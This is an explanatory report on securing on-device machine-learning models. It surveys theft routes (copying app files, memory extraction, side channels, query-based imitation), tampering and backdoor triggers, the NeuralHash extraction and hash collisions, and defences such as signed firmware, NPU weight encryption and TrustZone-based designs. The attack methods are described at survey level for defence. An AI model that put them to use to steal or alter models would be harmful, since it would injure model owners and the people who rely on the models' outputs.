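# Securing connected devices that hold machine-learning models against theft and tampering

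## What a model on a device is, and what protects it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a computer has calculated from examples, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Calculating those numbers is called training, and it usually takes place in a data centre. Using the finished model on new data is called inference. For example, a model might take a camera picture and return the answer "pedestrian, left side of the road". In the older arrangement, the camera or phone sent its data over the network to a data centre, which ran the model and sent back the answer. Many products, including phones, cars, drones, factory controllers and medical instruments, now store and run the model themselves. Engineers call this edge AI because the computing happens at the edge of the network.

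*Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020), a design note for the chip designer Arm, gives four reasons for moving models onto devices. The first is delay, since a machine that must react within a fixed time may not be able to wait for data to cross a network, however fast the servers are. The second is bandwidth, because the radio networks built for small sensors lack the capacity for raw sensor data, and sending it over a mobile network can cost too much. The third is power, since a battery-powered sensor that watches for a rare fault would drain its battery by transmitting everything it records. The fourth is privacy, since recordings that never leave the device cannot leak in transit. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, adds that a local model keeps working when the connection fails. It is less confident about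 the privacy benefit, because many devices ship with cloud services switched on by default, and data may leave them anyway.

These models vary widely in size. According to Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion weights. It stores them in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and uses between 1 and 4 billion of them at a time. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reported that Google had adapted a smaller language model, Gemma 4 E2B, to the processor in its Pixel phones so that apps can use it offline. The sample network in STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide to one of the company's microcontrollers, has only 20,410 weights and takes up 20 kilobytes.

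A device of any size has to store the model's architecture, its weights, and the code that reads the weights and does the calculations layer by layer. The architecture specifies the network's layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. The weights are the numbers learned in training. On a very small device, all of this may be part of the firmware, the built-in software that the maker installs as one block, while a more capable device can keep the model in a separate file. The weights are usually the most valuable part, because they come from long training and tuning for one particular job.

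### Two aims of protection

A company that runs its model on a server can restrict physical access to it. Once the model ships inside a product, every buyer has a copy, and so does anyone who finds or steals a unit. Vakulenko sets two goals for protecting a model on a device. The device should run only an authentic model, and the model's internals should stay hidden. Security engineers call the first goal integrity, meaning that the outputs remain the ones the maker's model would give, and the second confidentiality.

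When confidentiality fails, the maker loses first. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of model theft from phones and other connected devices, that a leaked model gives away the research and development that went into it. Other people can lose too, because an attacker with a full copy can more easily test whether a given person's records were in the training data. The attacker can also use the copy to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a model misread them. If the model checks faces at a door, a misread face could harm the people who rely on that door for security.

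When integrity fails, the harm falls on whoever acts on the output, such as a driver, patient or plant operator. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of a simple pressure alarm, with no model weights, whose trigger someone moves from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The change may not be noticeable until the pressure rises.

A model may need protection against tampering even when theft hardly matters. Google publishes its Gemma models for anyone to download, so a thief gains next to nothing by copying one from a phone, but a hidden change to it could do as much harm as a change to a secret model. Research on defences still leans towards theft. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks against on-device models and 44 on defences. Model theft was the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and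 half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but the reviewers found no defence papers on them.

### Routes to a copy and routes to tampering

Nayan and colleagues sort thefts by the place where the attacker gets hold of the model.

- The attacker takes the stored file, by unpacking an app from an app store or by reading the device's storage. If the maker left the file in plain form, the theft is complete.
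- The attacker copies the model from working memory. An encrypted model normally has to become readable before the processor can use it, and someone who controls the device's software can wait for that moment.
- The attacker measures the chip from outside. Its power use, its electromagnetic emissions and its timing all vary with the sums it is doing. Such a leak is a side channel, and it can give away the architecture and sometimes the weights.
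- The attacker puts questions to the model, records the answers and trains an imitation on the pairs. This needs no view of the inside and yields a likeness, which may be close enough.

They illustrate these routes with a hypothetical health app that diagnoses skin cancer on the phone. The developer encrypts the model file, so the thief tries to take the model from memory instead. The developer then moves the model into protected memory, so the thief monitors the traffic between that memory and the rest of the phone. When random shuffling defeats the monitoring, the thief resorts to querying the model. In practice, a defence on one route makes theft only as difficult as the easiest route that remains.

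Tampering has its own routes, and some of them leave the model file alone.

- The attacker replaces or edits the stored model. The new version may behave normally except on inputs that carry some chosen feature, which makes the change hard to notice.
- The attacker changes the software around the model, for instance the step that prepares a picture before inference.
- The attacker reinstalls an older version that the maker really did release and that has a known flaw.
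- The attacker disturbs the computation while it runs. Fault injection, or glitching, means upsetting a chip, for example with a brief drop in voltage, so that it makes a useful error such as skipping a check. Other methods flip single bits of the weights in memory.

Fooling an intact model with an altered image differs from tampering because it changes nothing in the device. A stolen copy of the model makes this much easier, so theft can lead to false outputs even on devices that nobody has tampered with.

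### The five protections in Arm's design note

Vakulenko describes five protective mechanisms, the first of which uses digital signatures to check that firmware is authentic. The maker uses a private key to compute a signature from the firmware and attaches it. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. If even one bit of the firmware changes, verification fails.

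Such a check is only as good as the software that performs it, so the first check must be done by code that nobody can alter. PSA Certified's *Platform Security Model* (2023), the top-level document of a certification scheme that grew out of Arm's work, assigns this role to the boot ROM, a small piece of code on the chip that always runs first and cannot be modified after manufacture. Together with the chip's basic keys, the boot ROM anchors the root of trust, the small part of the hardware and software on which all other security checks depend. In a process called secure boot, the boot ROM verifies the next piece of software before starting it, that piece verifies the one after, and so on. The same process compares version numbers and rejects releases older than a stored minimum, which prevents attackers from exploiting those older versions.

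The check that protects the firmware image also covers a model stored inside it. It covers a model in a separate file only if the maker extends it to the file system. If another company supplies the model and updates it on its own schedule, the device needs an additional key to verify the model.

A signature does not hide the model, so keeping the model confidential requires encryption, which scrambles it with a secret key. This is harder than protecting it with a signature, because the device needs the secret key to decrypt the model, and a thief may have the device. Checking a signature requires only a public key, which a thief cannot use to sign anything, and PSA Certified's rule is that the private key should never be on the device. Vakulenko advises handling the decryption key only in a secure processing environment, which hardware separates from the rest of the system. A common form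 is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode whose memory ordinary software on the device, including the operating system, cannot read. This advice does not cover where the decrypted model is stored, and anyone who controls the operating system can access a model in ordinary memory.

The maker also has to load the key onto the device, often at a factory run by a contractor. Vakulenko considers strict control over secrets on a factory floor complicated and expensive, and sees a substantial risk that someone there could obtain the key. The maker can install physically secured equipment for loading keys. Alternatively, the chip manufacturer or a trusted distributor can supply the chip with starter keys that protect the model key while it is loaded. With starter keys, the maker can even wait to load the model key until the customer has connected the device, so the factory never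 handles it.

Chips have debug ports, connections through which engineers read memory and control the processor during development. An open port in a finished product defeats most of the other protections because it gives access to memory at any time, including while the model is decrypted. In Vakulenko's design, the port works only in a debug mode that authorised parties can switch on. PSA Certified also requires the device to restart before it enters such a mode, and the keys to securely stored data must be inaccessible while someone is debugging the root of trust.

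The remaining protection is a set of countermeasures against physical attack. Vakulenko uses "side channel" both for reading a chip's timing and for disturbing its voltage, while PSA Certified distinguishes side channels from glitching. PSA Certified recommends keeping a chip's root secrets in shielded locations, which are storage that resists probing and may also resist power analysis and glitching. A chip's resistance depends on the threats its maker expected and the certification level the maker wanted. Vakulenko wrote in 2020 that cheap automated tools had already made these physical attacks possible for casual hackers.

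### One encrypted model, from the developer to the chip

The STM32N6, a commercial microcontroller with a built-in neural processor, supports the encryption step. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* documents the feature, and the company's guide applies it to the 20-kilobyte sample network.

The developer starts with an ordinary model file, in which the architecture and weights are both readable. A compiler turns the architecture into program code for the chip and puts the weights in a raw, unencrypted data file. The developer then connects a board carrying the same chip to a computer and sends the weights to the board. The neural processor encrypts them under a 128-bit key and returns them, which takes about a fifth of a second for the sample. The encrypted file replaces the plain one, which stays on the developer's computer under another name, so anyone who breaks into that computer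 can get the weights without attacking the device.

Only the encrypted weights should be stored in the product's flash memory, which is outside the processor chip and therefore the easiest part to read. The encryption depends on the address where the weights will be stored, so decryption fails if the file is moved. Before inference, a trusted application loads the key into the neural processor, which then fetches the weights piece by piece and decrypts them as they arrive. This adds three or four clock cycles. According to STMicroelectronics, the decrypted weights never leave the neural processor, and there is "no easy way" to retrieve them from inside it. Attackers therefore cannot read most of the weights from working memory. The chip's emissions may still reveal information about the weights, because the neural processor computes with the decrypted values.

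The feature does not protect the whole model. Some networks contain steps that the neural processor cannot do, so the main processor does them instead. The main processor cannot decrypt, so the neural processor first writes unencrypted copies of the weights for those steps into working memory. In the sample network, the only such step is the last, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and has no weights to expose, but other networks may expose weights this way. The feature also does not encrypt the program code, so the network's architecture can be read from the device unless the maker protects it by other means. The maker is also responsible for provisioning keys. The documentation prints the sample project's default key in full, so that key is fine for a demonstration but would not protect a product on sale.

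### Shared keys, unique keys and one model for all

A maker can put the same key, called a class secret, in every unit of a product. *Encrypted FIP Support* (Garg, 2020), a set of slides on firmware encryption for Arm chips, describes the tradeoff. One encrypted image serves the whole product line and updates are simple, but an attack on the key affects the whole line. Breaking one unit therefore exposes all of them. In one real case, Keerthy wrote on the support forum of the chip maker Texas Instruments that the encryption key is common to all samples that start from the same files.

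If each device has its own key, a leaked key exposes only that device, and a file copied from one unit is useless in another. Espressif, which makes inexpensive wireless chips, says its flash encryption has this effect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends binding a model's encryption to individual devices for the same reason. The drawback is that the device maker has to manage a different encrypted image for every unit.

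Linaro, the company Garg worked for, built a scheme that gives some of the benefits of both shared and per-device keys. The maker ships the firmware encrypted under the shared key. At the first start, the device decrypts it, re-encrypts it under its own key and stores the result. Later starts use only the device's key. Re-encryption would invalidate a signature over the encrypted file, so Linaro signs the plain firmware, encrypts it, and adds an outer check value that the device can recompute. The shared key is still a weak point because every new unit needs it once.

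The model is itself a class secret, because every unit holds the same weights under the encryption, whether the units share a key or each have their own. A maker can issue a new key after a leak, but leaked weights keep their value for as long as the product uses them. Vakulenko wrote in 2020 that physical attacks are too costly to repeat on many devices, but that attackers who extract a decrypted model from one device can use it in a software attack on millions.

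Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, measured a version of this with image classifiers. They built adversarial examples, which are inputs doctored to cause errors, on one exposed copy and tried them on other units. Adversarial training, a common defence that trains the model on such inputs, stopped none of them. Their own defence gives each unit a slightly different model by altering the weights and rearranging the layers. With it, about 49 percent of attacks failed across five attack methods, and the altered models did about 3 percent worse on their normal task. When the attacker had the original model from which all the variants were made, only 20 percent of attacks failed.

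## Models copied from phones: surveys of apps and Apple's NeuralHash

Phone apps are the easiest place to measure how often makers protect the models they ship. An Android app comes as an installation package, in effect a compressed folder, that anyone can download and unpack, so researchers can check thousands of models at once. This would be far harder with cars or factory controllers.

### The first counts

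In *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) examined the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all. They searched the apps' code for traces of machine-learning frameworks, the software libraries that load and run models. In September 2018 they found traces in 211 apps, which made up 1.3 percent of the sample but 11.9 percent of its downloads.

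The team extracted 176 models from 71 of the 211 apps, though later papers sometimes give 211 as the number of models extracted. The team could tell how well developers had protected 120 models. Of these, 23 were encrypted, 24 were obfuscated, and 73 had no protection. Developers had obfuscated models by removing layer names and other readable text, which makes a model harder to understand. An obfuscated model still runs, so a thief can use it.

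These figures could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues extracted no models from the other 140 apps, some of which may have hidden theirs well, so the sample probably leans towards unprotected models. But they also counted a model as encrypted when the developer had only used a private file format.

Sun, Sun and colleagues studied model protection more directly in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020). They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their tool, ModelXRay, finds the likely model files in each app and measures their entropy, or how random their bytes look. Encrypted data scores close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the tool's threshold for encryption was 7.99.

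"Mind Your Weight(s)" reports 1,468 apps with models on the device, of which 602 (41 percent) left the models unprotected. The share ranged from 34 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant to 74 percent on Google Play. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 (about 65 percent) had no protection.

Different suppliers probably explain part of the gap between the stores. Many of the Chinese apps used licensed models from SenseTime, a company that sells face recognition and similar functions to app developers. Encryption was available for SenseTime's framework, and more than 79 percent of the apps using the framework had protected models, compared with around 20 percent of apps built on Google's TensorFlow. A company that sells models has more to lose from a leak than a developer who needs one feature to work, and it can build the encryption once for all its customers.

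### What has changed since

Nayan and colleagues reran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found some 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct, since many apps ship identical files. Simple copying could extract 48.81 percent of all the models and 33.83 percent of the distinct ones. The rate rose throughout the four years they plotted, even though developers had more tools for protecting models to choose from.

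Decrypting a one-megabyte model took 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone, so the computation involved does not explain this. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the tools are the obstacle, because most work only with one vendor's products or one framework. Several of the research tools were written for TensorFlow, which accounted for only about 7 percent of the models they collected.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a newer count in *THEMIS*, which presents a tool that adds a hidden watermark to a model so that its owner can identify a stolen copy. They crawled 63,121 Google Play apps in categories where image recognition is common, such as medicine and education, and found 403 apps with models in TFLite, Google's format for phones. Of these models, 1,345 were unencrypted and 21 were encrypted, so fewer than 2 percent had encryption. This gives no sign of improvement since Sun and colleagues'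 count, in which 26 percent of Google Play apps encrypted their models, but it doesn't show a collapse either. The newer figure covers models, not apps, and only one format, and Sun and colleagues had already found that apps using the less common frameworks, including TFLite, were the least protected.

These counts all cover Android apps. For Apple's devices, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026) examined 1,137 files and bundles in the format of Core ML, Apple's framework for on-device models. Of these, 368 exposed their weights in plain form, so an attacker only had to read the file to get them. Core ML offers encryption, as Nayan and colleagues note, so developers could have protected these weights.

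The same scan also found a smaller leak, in which all 166 bundles of one type carried Apple's internal build labels and version details of the software that produced the bundles. Each label is unique to a build, so an outsider can use the labels to link one release to another and spot models that Apple has not announced.

### Taking the decrypted model from memory

Encryption protects a model only until the app decrypts it into memory. Sun and colleagues tested how easily a thief could take it from there. They ran apps with encrypted models under ordinary analysis software and searched the memory for the decrypted models. They kept the method simple to see what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do.

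The researchers often struggled to get the model to run, because many of the Chinese apps were for loans or banking and required a local phone number or bank account before the face check. Of 82 apps, they triggered the model in 29 and extracted it from 18 of those (62 percent, although the paper prints 66). Because apps share suppliers' models, the same models and protection appeared in 347 apps.

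Of the 15 extractions the researchers describe in detail, 12 needed only the default method, which inspects memory at the moment the app frees it. The apps had not erased the decrypted model first, so it could stay readable in memory for a long time.

Some developers took extra steps to protect their models. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed the encrypted models into an archive and encrypted that too, but the researchers still found the models readable in memory. The developer of a malware detector left the model unencrypted but encrypted the description of its inputs, a list of more than a thousand features of the app under inspection. The model is useless without this list, which the researchers also recovered from memory.

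Later attempts with the same method were less successful. Nayan and colleagues found 27 distinct encrypted models in the two formats that the extraction tool handles, tried ten at random and recovered no complete and usable model. In Huang and colleagues' pilot study for *THEMIS*, the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models they tried, sometimes because the developer had used unfamiliar decryption code.

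Newer tools did much better, so this result is weak evidence of progress by the defenders. *THEMIS* extracted 19 of its 21 encrypted models (90.48 percent) by also recording how an app calls its model. *DEMISTIFY* (2024) automated the whole process, from finding a model inside an app to running it for the attacker's own purposes, and succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps. Nayan and colleagues' failures were also due in large part to registration forms and features they could not trigger. A thief with a local phone number and bank account would get past some of those.

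When Sun and colleagues warned 12 large companies about leaked models, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not known what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect the models, and one of them was waiting for hardware support. The usual hardware protection is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment.

### Which published attacks and defences work

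Only a small part of the research on model theft covers copying models from files and memory. Nayan and colleagues listed 25 published attacks and 25 defences, looked for the code of each, and gave two graduate students in cybersecurity up to a week to reproduce the published results with it. The table totals their findings by the route that each project attacks or defends.

| Route | Attacks listed | With public code | Reproduced | Defences listed | With public code | Reproduced |
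|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App files and device memory | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Side channels and internal data traffic | 14 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Questions put to the model | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The methods were easier to reproduce on their original test models than to apply to models from real apps. The team reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, which infers a network's architecture from its memory traffic, but the method failed on the collected models because the log files did not match. ML-Doctor, a toolkit for imitating a model from its outputs, reached 92 to 94 percent accuracy in its original setting, but the team had only eight app models in the right format and could not load any of them.

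The defences had similar trouble. ShadowNet, which splits a model between protected memory and the phone's graphics chip, worked on the networks from its own paper, but only after a lot of manual work, including writing new code for each model. The team could not test it on the models they had collected. Plain file encryption was the easiest defence to use. It also used about 3 joules in their test, compared with roughly 30 for two defences that distort a model's answers to mislead imitators.

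The attacks that failed should give a maker only limited reassurance. Most of the side-channel attacks dropped out because they had no published code, so the exercise didn't test whether a skilled attacker with time and the right equipment could carry them out. It does show which thefts are easy today. Copying a plain file from an app takes almost no skill and works on thousands of apps at once, while extracting a model from memory takes some work on each app, though less as the tools improve.

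### What a copy is worth

Sun and colleagues also estimated the value of a stolen model. A thief might save the licence fee or the cost of developing the model. One supplier, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its model without an online check. Sun and colleagues put the development cost at $772,040. That development cost assumes five engineers working for a year ($725,000), storage and computing ($38,040), and the labelling of 750,000 images ($9,000).

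Salaries make up 94 percent of that sum, so it depends almost entirely on how many people worked on the model and for how long. A developer who adapts a free public model spends far less. The paper argues that the damage could reach millions of dollars once lost customers and market share are included, but it does not measure those losses.

Shared licences are better evidence that people want to use these models without paying. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps carried the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of this sharing may have been legitimate, but the researchers thought illegal use was likely.

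The resale price also doesn't include what a copy is worth to a fraudster. Of the 1,468 apps, 872 used liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person rather than, say, a photograph. More than 100 banking and loan apps ran models on the phone, with face recognition to confirm who was applying. One SenseTime liveness model appeared in 81 apps. Anyone who learns to fool that model can try the same trick on all 81, and may gain more from one fraudulent loan than from selling the file.

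### Building misleading inputs from a copy

To make an adversarial example, an attacker wants to know how the model's output shifts when each pixel changes slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate this directly and test the result in private as often as necessary, instead of having to query a working product repeatedly and estimate the shifts from its outputs.

The file formats for phone models are a minor obstacle to attackers. An app only needs to run its model forwards, from picture to answer, so the format leaves out what the backward calculation requires. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, describe a tool that converts phone models back into a form that supports the backward calculation.

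They also describe an easier attack on apps built with transfer learning, the common practice of retraining part of a free public model for a new task. An attacker who can identify the public model can use it to build a model similar to the app's and prepare the misleading inputs on that. The attack worked on 38 of 53 Android apps that used transfer learning. Another team used companion Android apps to help attack models in iPhone apps, so weak protection on one platform can undo better protection on the other.

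Huang, Zheng and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical against other people's phones, because the owner normally decides where the camera points and a stranger can't easily get a doctored picture into the app. That seems right for a skin cancer app, whose user wants a correct answer. It is much less reassuring for an identity check, where the person trying to fool the model holds the phone.

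Attackers can also use a stolen copy to learn how to plant a hidden trigger in the model and then distribute the altered app, but this attack requires changing the software on the victim's device.

### NeuralHash

Apple's NeuralHash had hardly any resale value, but its extraction led to problems within hours. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material in pictures people upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. NeuralHash, the part of the system that would run on the phone, is a neural network of more than 200 layers that reduces a picture to a short number called a hash, apparently 96 bits long.

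NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. NeuralHash could only detect whether two pictures were versions of the same image. Apple had not trained it on abuse images, and it could not identify new ones.

Apple (2021) set out the whole process in its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*:

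1. The phone hashes each photo on its way to iCloud and compares the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. The encryption keeps the phone from learning whether there was a match.
2. The phone uploads the result in encrypted form along with the photo. Apple's servers can read the matches only when an account has passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 images.
3. A second, different perceptual hash on the server checks the matching pictures.
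4. A person at Apple looks at low-resolution versions. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child protection organisation.

Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photographs and got three false matches. To choose the threshold, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. That figure covers only accidental matches, not 30 pictures made to match on purpose. Apple gave the danger of such deliberate matches as its reason for the second hash.

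A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar then found a version of NeuralHash already in iOS 14.3, although Apple planned to introduce the feature with iOS 15. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* reported that the developer rebuilt the hidden code in Python and published the findings. Ygvar also supplied a tool that converts the model to ONNX, an open format that common machine-learning software can run. Cory Cornelius used this work to make a collision, which is a pair of different pictures with the same hash.

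All of this happened within hours. MacRumors reported the extraction as that morning's news, and Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, mentioned the collision shortly before noon on 18 August. The next day a reader commented on his post that the colliding images had gone from resembling noise to roughly resembling photographs within 24 hours. Schneier also relayed early tests in which NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Apple's document had listed cropping among the changes it should tolerate.

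The speed is possible because matching requires a perceptual hash to give similar pictures similar hashes. A small change to a picture therefore moves the hash a little, and a program with access to the model can keep the changes that bring the hash closer to a chosen target.

Apple replied that the extracted version was generic, not the final version for iCloud Photos. It also pointed to the second hash, which it kept secret on its servers, and to the human reviewers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, told the news site Motherboard that if the extracted version had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too, unless Apple redesigned it.

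Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, argues in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* that the collision changed little. He distinguishes two attacks. One is evasion, in which somebody alters an abuse image until its hash no longer matches the list. An attacker who knows the model can check whether an alteration worked, and Rescorla sees no clear defence. But the system was not designed to stop determined evaders, who could turn off iCloud Photos.

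In forgery, an attacker makes a harmless-looking picture that matches the secret list and sends it to a victim. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a hash from the list, and the picture must then pass the second hash and the human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, similarly argued in the MacRumors report that an attacker would need more than 30 such pictures and would achieve little beyond annoying Apple's reviewers.

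Rescorla saw weak spots in the defences. Anyone who has an image from the list can compute its hash, so he expected some of the hashes to get out. The second hash helps only if images that collide under NeuralHash rarely collide under the second hash too, and Apple had published nothing that would let outsiders judge this. 9to5Mac reported that Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow had found an easy way to tell the two colliding images apart. This is some evidence in Apple's favour, although Cornelius had built that pair to fool only NeuralHash.

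Schneier's objection was broader. He called the plan "a bad idea from the start" and thought Apple had checked the cryptography without considering how people would attack the system as a whole. Many critics had bigger concerns than the collision. According to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*, more than 90 civil society groups urged Apple to drop the plan because of the threat to privacy, security and free speech.

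Rescorla and Weaver have the better argument on false accusations, but only because Apple kept some of the checks off the phone. An attacker with a copy of NeuralHash can test images against it without limit, but can't do the same with a secret hash on a server or a human reviewer. A loan app that accepts the phone's own face-check result has neither of these safeguards.

Apple could not easily have kept NeuralHash secret. It had promised that outside researchers could inspect the code on the phone and confirm that it did only what Apple described. Rescorla points out that hiding the model would have undercut that promise. A maker who wants outsiders to be able to check a model has to assume that attackers will study it too. The leak cost Apple no sales, but it gave people who already distrusted the system a working demonstration of how to fool its first step. Apple postponed the feature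 in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it.

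## Running the model inside a secure processor mode

Sun and colleagues warned companies about leaked models, and one of those companies was waiting for hardware support. Most phones already contain suitable hardware, which on Arm processors is called TrustZone. It divides the device into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and all the apps, and a secure world, which runs a second, much smaller operating system and a few trusted applications. Each processor core can work in either world, and a special instruction switches it between them.

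*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardware that separates the secure world from the normal world. One controller marks up to eight blocks of memory as secure and rejects reads from the normal world. Another assigns each peripheral, such as a camera or a neural processor, to one of the worlds. This matters because many peripherals can read memory without going through the main processor.

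Engineers designed the secure world for programs that need little memory or computing power, and a language model needs a lot of both. Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabytes even with each weight rounded to 8 bits, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes. If the secure world reserved that much permanently, other apps would run short of memory. If it reserves the memory only when someone uses the model, the operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way, because TrustZone can only protect unbroken stretches of memory and the free memory on a running phone is scattered. Moving the data took up to 4.2 seconds in Wang and colleagues' tests. The complete cold start, including reading and decrypting the file, took 11.6 seconds.

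A model in the secure world has to run on the main processor, because phones assign the neural processor to the normal world at start-up. They do this because ordinary apps use it for jobs such as recognising text and retouching photos. On the test board, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could start its answer. The neural processor is 12.5 times faster at this, which would cut the wait to about 13 seconds.

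The obvious fix, putting a second copy of the neural processor's driver in the secure world, would add more than 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux the driver depends on. The entire secure operating system has only 17,000 lines. A mistake in any of the added lines could expose whatever else the secure world protects.

### How TZ-LLM loads the weights

Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, runs the whole model in the secure world. The model file is stored encrypted in flash memory. The model key, which decrypts the file, is itself encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. The secure operating system releases the model key only to the trusted application that runs the model.

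The system saves time by loading weights while it computes. A language model works through its layers in a fixed order, and each layer uses only its own weights, so the software always knows which weights it will need next. It brings them in as follows:

1. The secure world asks Linux for more memory and checks that the new piece directly adjoins the previous one.
2. Linux copies encrypted weights from flash into the new piece, which is still unprotected.
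3. The secure world extends its protected block over the new piece, and from then on Linux cannot read it.
4. The trusted application decrypts the weights and compares them with stored checksums, in case Linux delivered something else.

Once the model has finished its answer, the secure world wipes the memory and releases it, working backward from the last layers so that the protected block stays contiguous. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay loaded, and the model can start its next answer while the other layers load.

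TZ-LLM works less well for models that use only some of their weights for each answer, because it loads all of them. Apple's larger on-device model is one of these, so TZ-LLM would probably suit it poorly.

### Sharing the neural processor

TZ-LLM leaves most of the driver in Linux and puts about 1,000 lines in the secure world. The Linux part handles scheduling and power. The secure part only starts the model's jobs and receives the results.

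Linux's normal queue holds an empty placeholder for each secure job. When the placeholder's turn comes, Linux hands the neural processor over to the secure driver. The driver first cuts off Linux's access to the processor's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the processor read secure memory. Otherwise, a job that Linux had started earlier could still be running when the secure memory became readable, and could copy the weights out. The driver also numbers its jobs so that Linux cannot repeat or reorder them.

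### What the protection costs in delay

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on a small computer board with a Rockchip processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. On three sets of realistic tasks, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76 to 91 percent compared with a simple baseline that started cold and didn't use the neural processor.

That is a weak baseline. Compared with a fairer one, an unprotected model that also loads its weights from flash each time, TZ-LLM lengthened the wait for the first token by 5 to 28 percent on average. Later tokens came 1 to 5 percent more slowly. The first-token wait grew most for 128-token prompts, by 22 to 55 percent, because neither reading from flash nor running the neural processor took long enough to hide the extra steps.

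Compared with an unprotected model that stays in memory all the time, the protected model's startup overhead reached 8.5 times. Most of that comes from loading the model when it is needed instead of keeping gigabytes of memory occupied, and an unprotected model loaded from flash has the same delay. Other apps also slow down a little. Scores on a standard speed test fell by up to 6.7 percent while the language model was processing prompts.

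These delays seem tolerable for an assistant on a phone, but the evidence comes from one board. App developers can't adopt the design on their own, because a phone maker would have to change both operating systems.

### Attacks that TZ-LLM leaves out

TZ-LLM should withstand an attacker who has taken over Linux, every app and even the other trusted applications, but its threat model excludes physical attacks on memory. TrustZone controls access to memory through the chip but does not encrypt the contents, so someone who reads the memory hardware directly would find decrypted weights. A cold-boot attack, for example, reads memory chips in the short time they keep their contents after losing power. Wang and colleagues expect future Arm hardware with memory encryption to solve the problem.

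The exclusion matters a lot to a company worried about theft, since the likely thief is a buyer who can open the case. STMicroelectronics' small chip protects better against such a buyer because it decrypts most weights only inside the neural processor.

Side channels are also outside the threat model, and TZ-LLM may add two new ones. Linux can see the size of each group of weights when it supplies the memory, and it can time the secure jobs. Wang and colleagues think this could reveal the model's architecture but not its weights, and they knew of no public case of a side channel revealing the weights of an on-device language model. Smaller networks have leaked through their chips' electromagnetic emissions. The design also relies on secure boot to ensure that the secure world's software is genuine, so a voltage glitch that bypasses secure boot would defeat it.

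### Keeping only the private weights inside

Many researchers have tried to avoid the memory and speed problems by keeping only part of the model in the TEE, while a graphics chip or neural processor in the normal world does most of the computation. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) attacked five such designs. DarkneTZ keeps the last layer inside, Serdab the first four layers, and Magnitude the largest 1 percent of the weights. SOTER keeps a randomly chosen fifth of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by secret numbers. ShadowNet keeps only steps that have no weights and disguises the weights left outside.

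All five have the same weakness. Developers often start with a public model and train it further on private data, which changes weights throughout the network. A thief can take the exposed weights from the device, fill the gaps with weights from the public model, and retrain the result on a few of the device's answers. This works because the exposed weights already contain much of what the private training added.

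With TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, the developer chooses what to hide before training begins. The public model stays unchanged and runs outside the TEE. The developer adds small new pieces called slices between its layers and trains only those on the private data. The software then repeatedly removes the least useful slices and retrains the rest, with the goal of losing no more than 1 percent of the accuracy. The remaining slices run inside the TEE, so a thief who copies everything outside it gets only the public model, which anyone can download.

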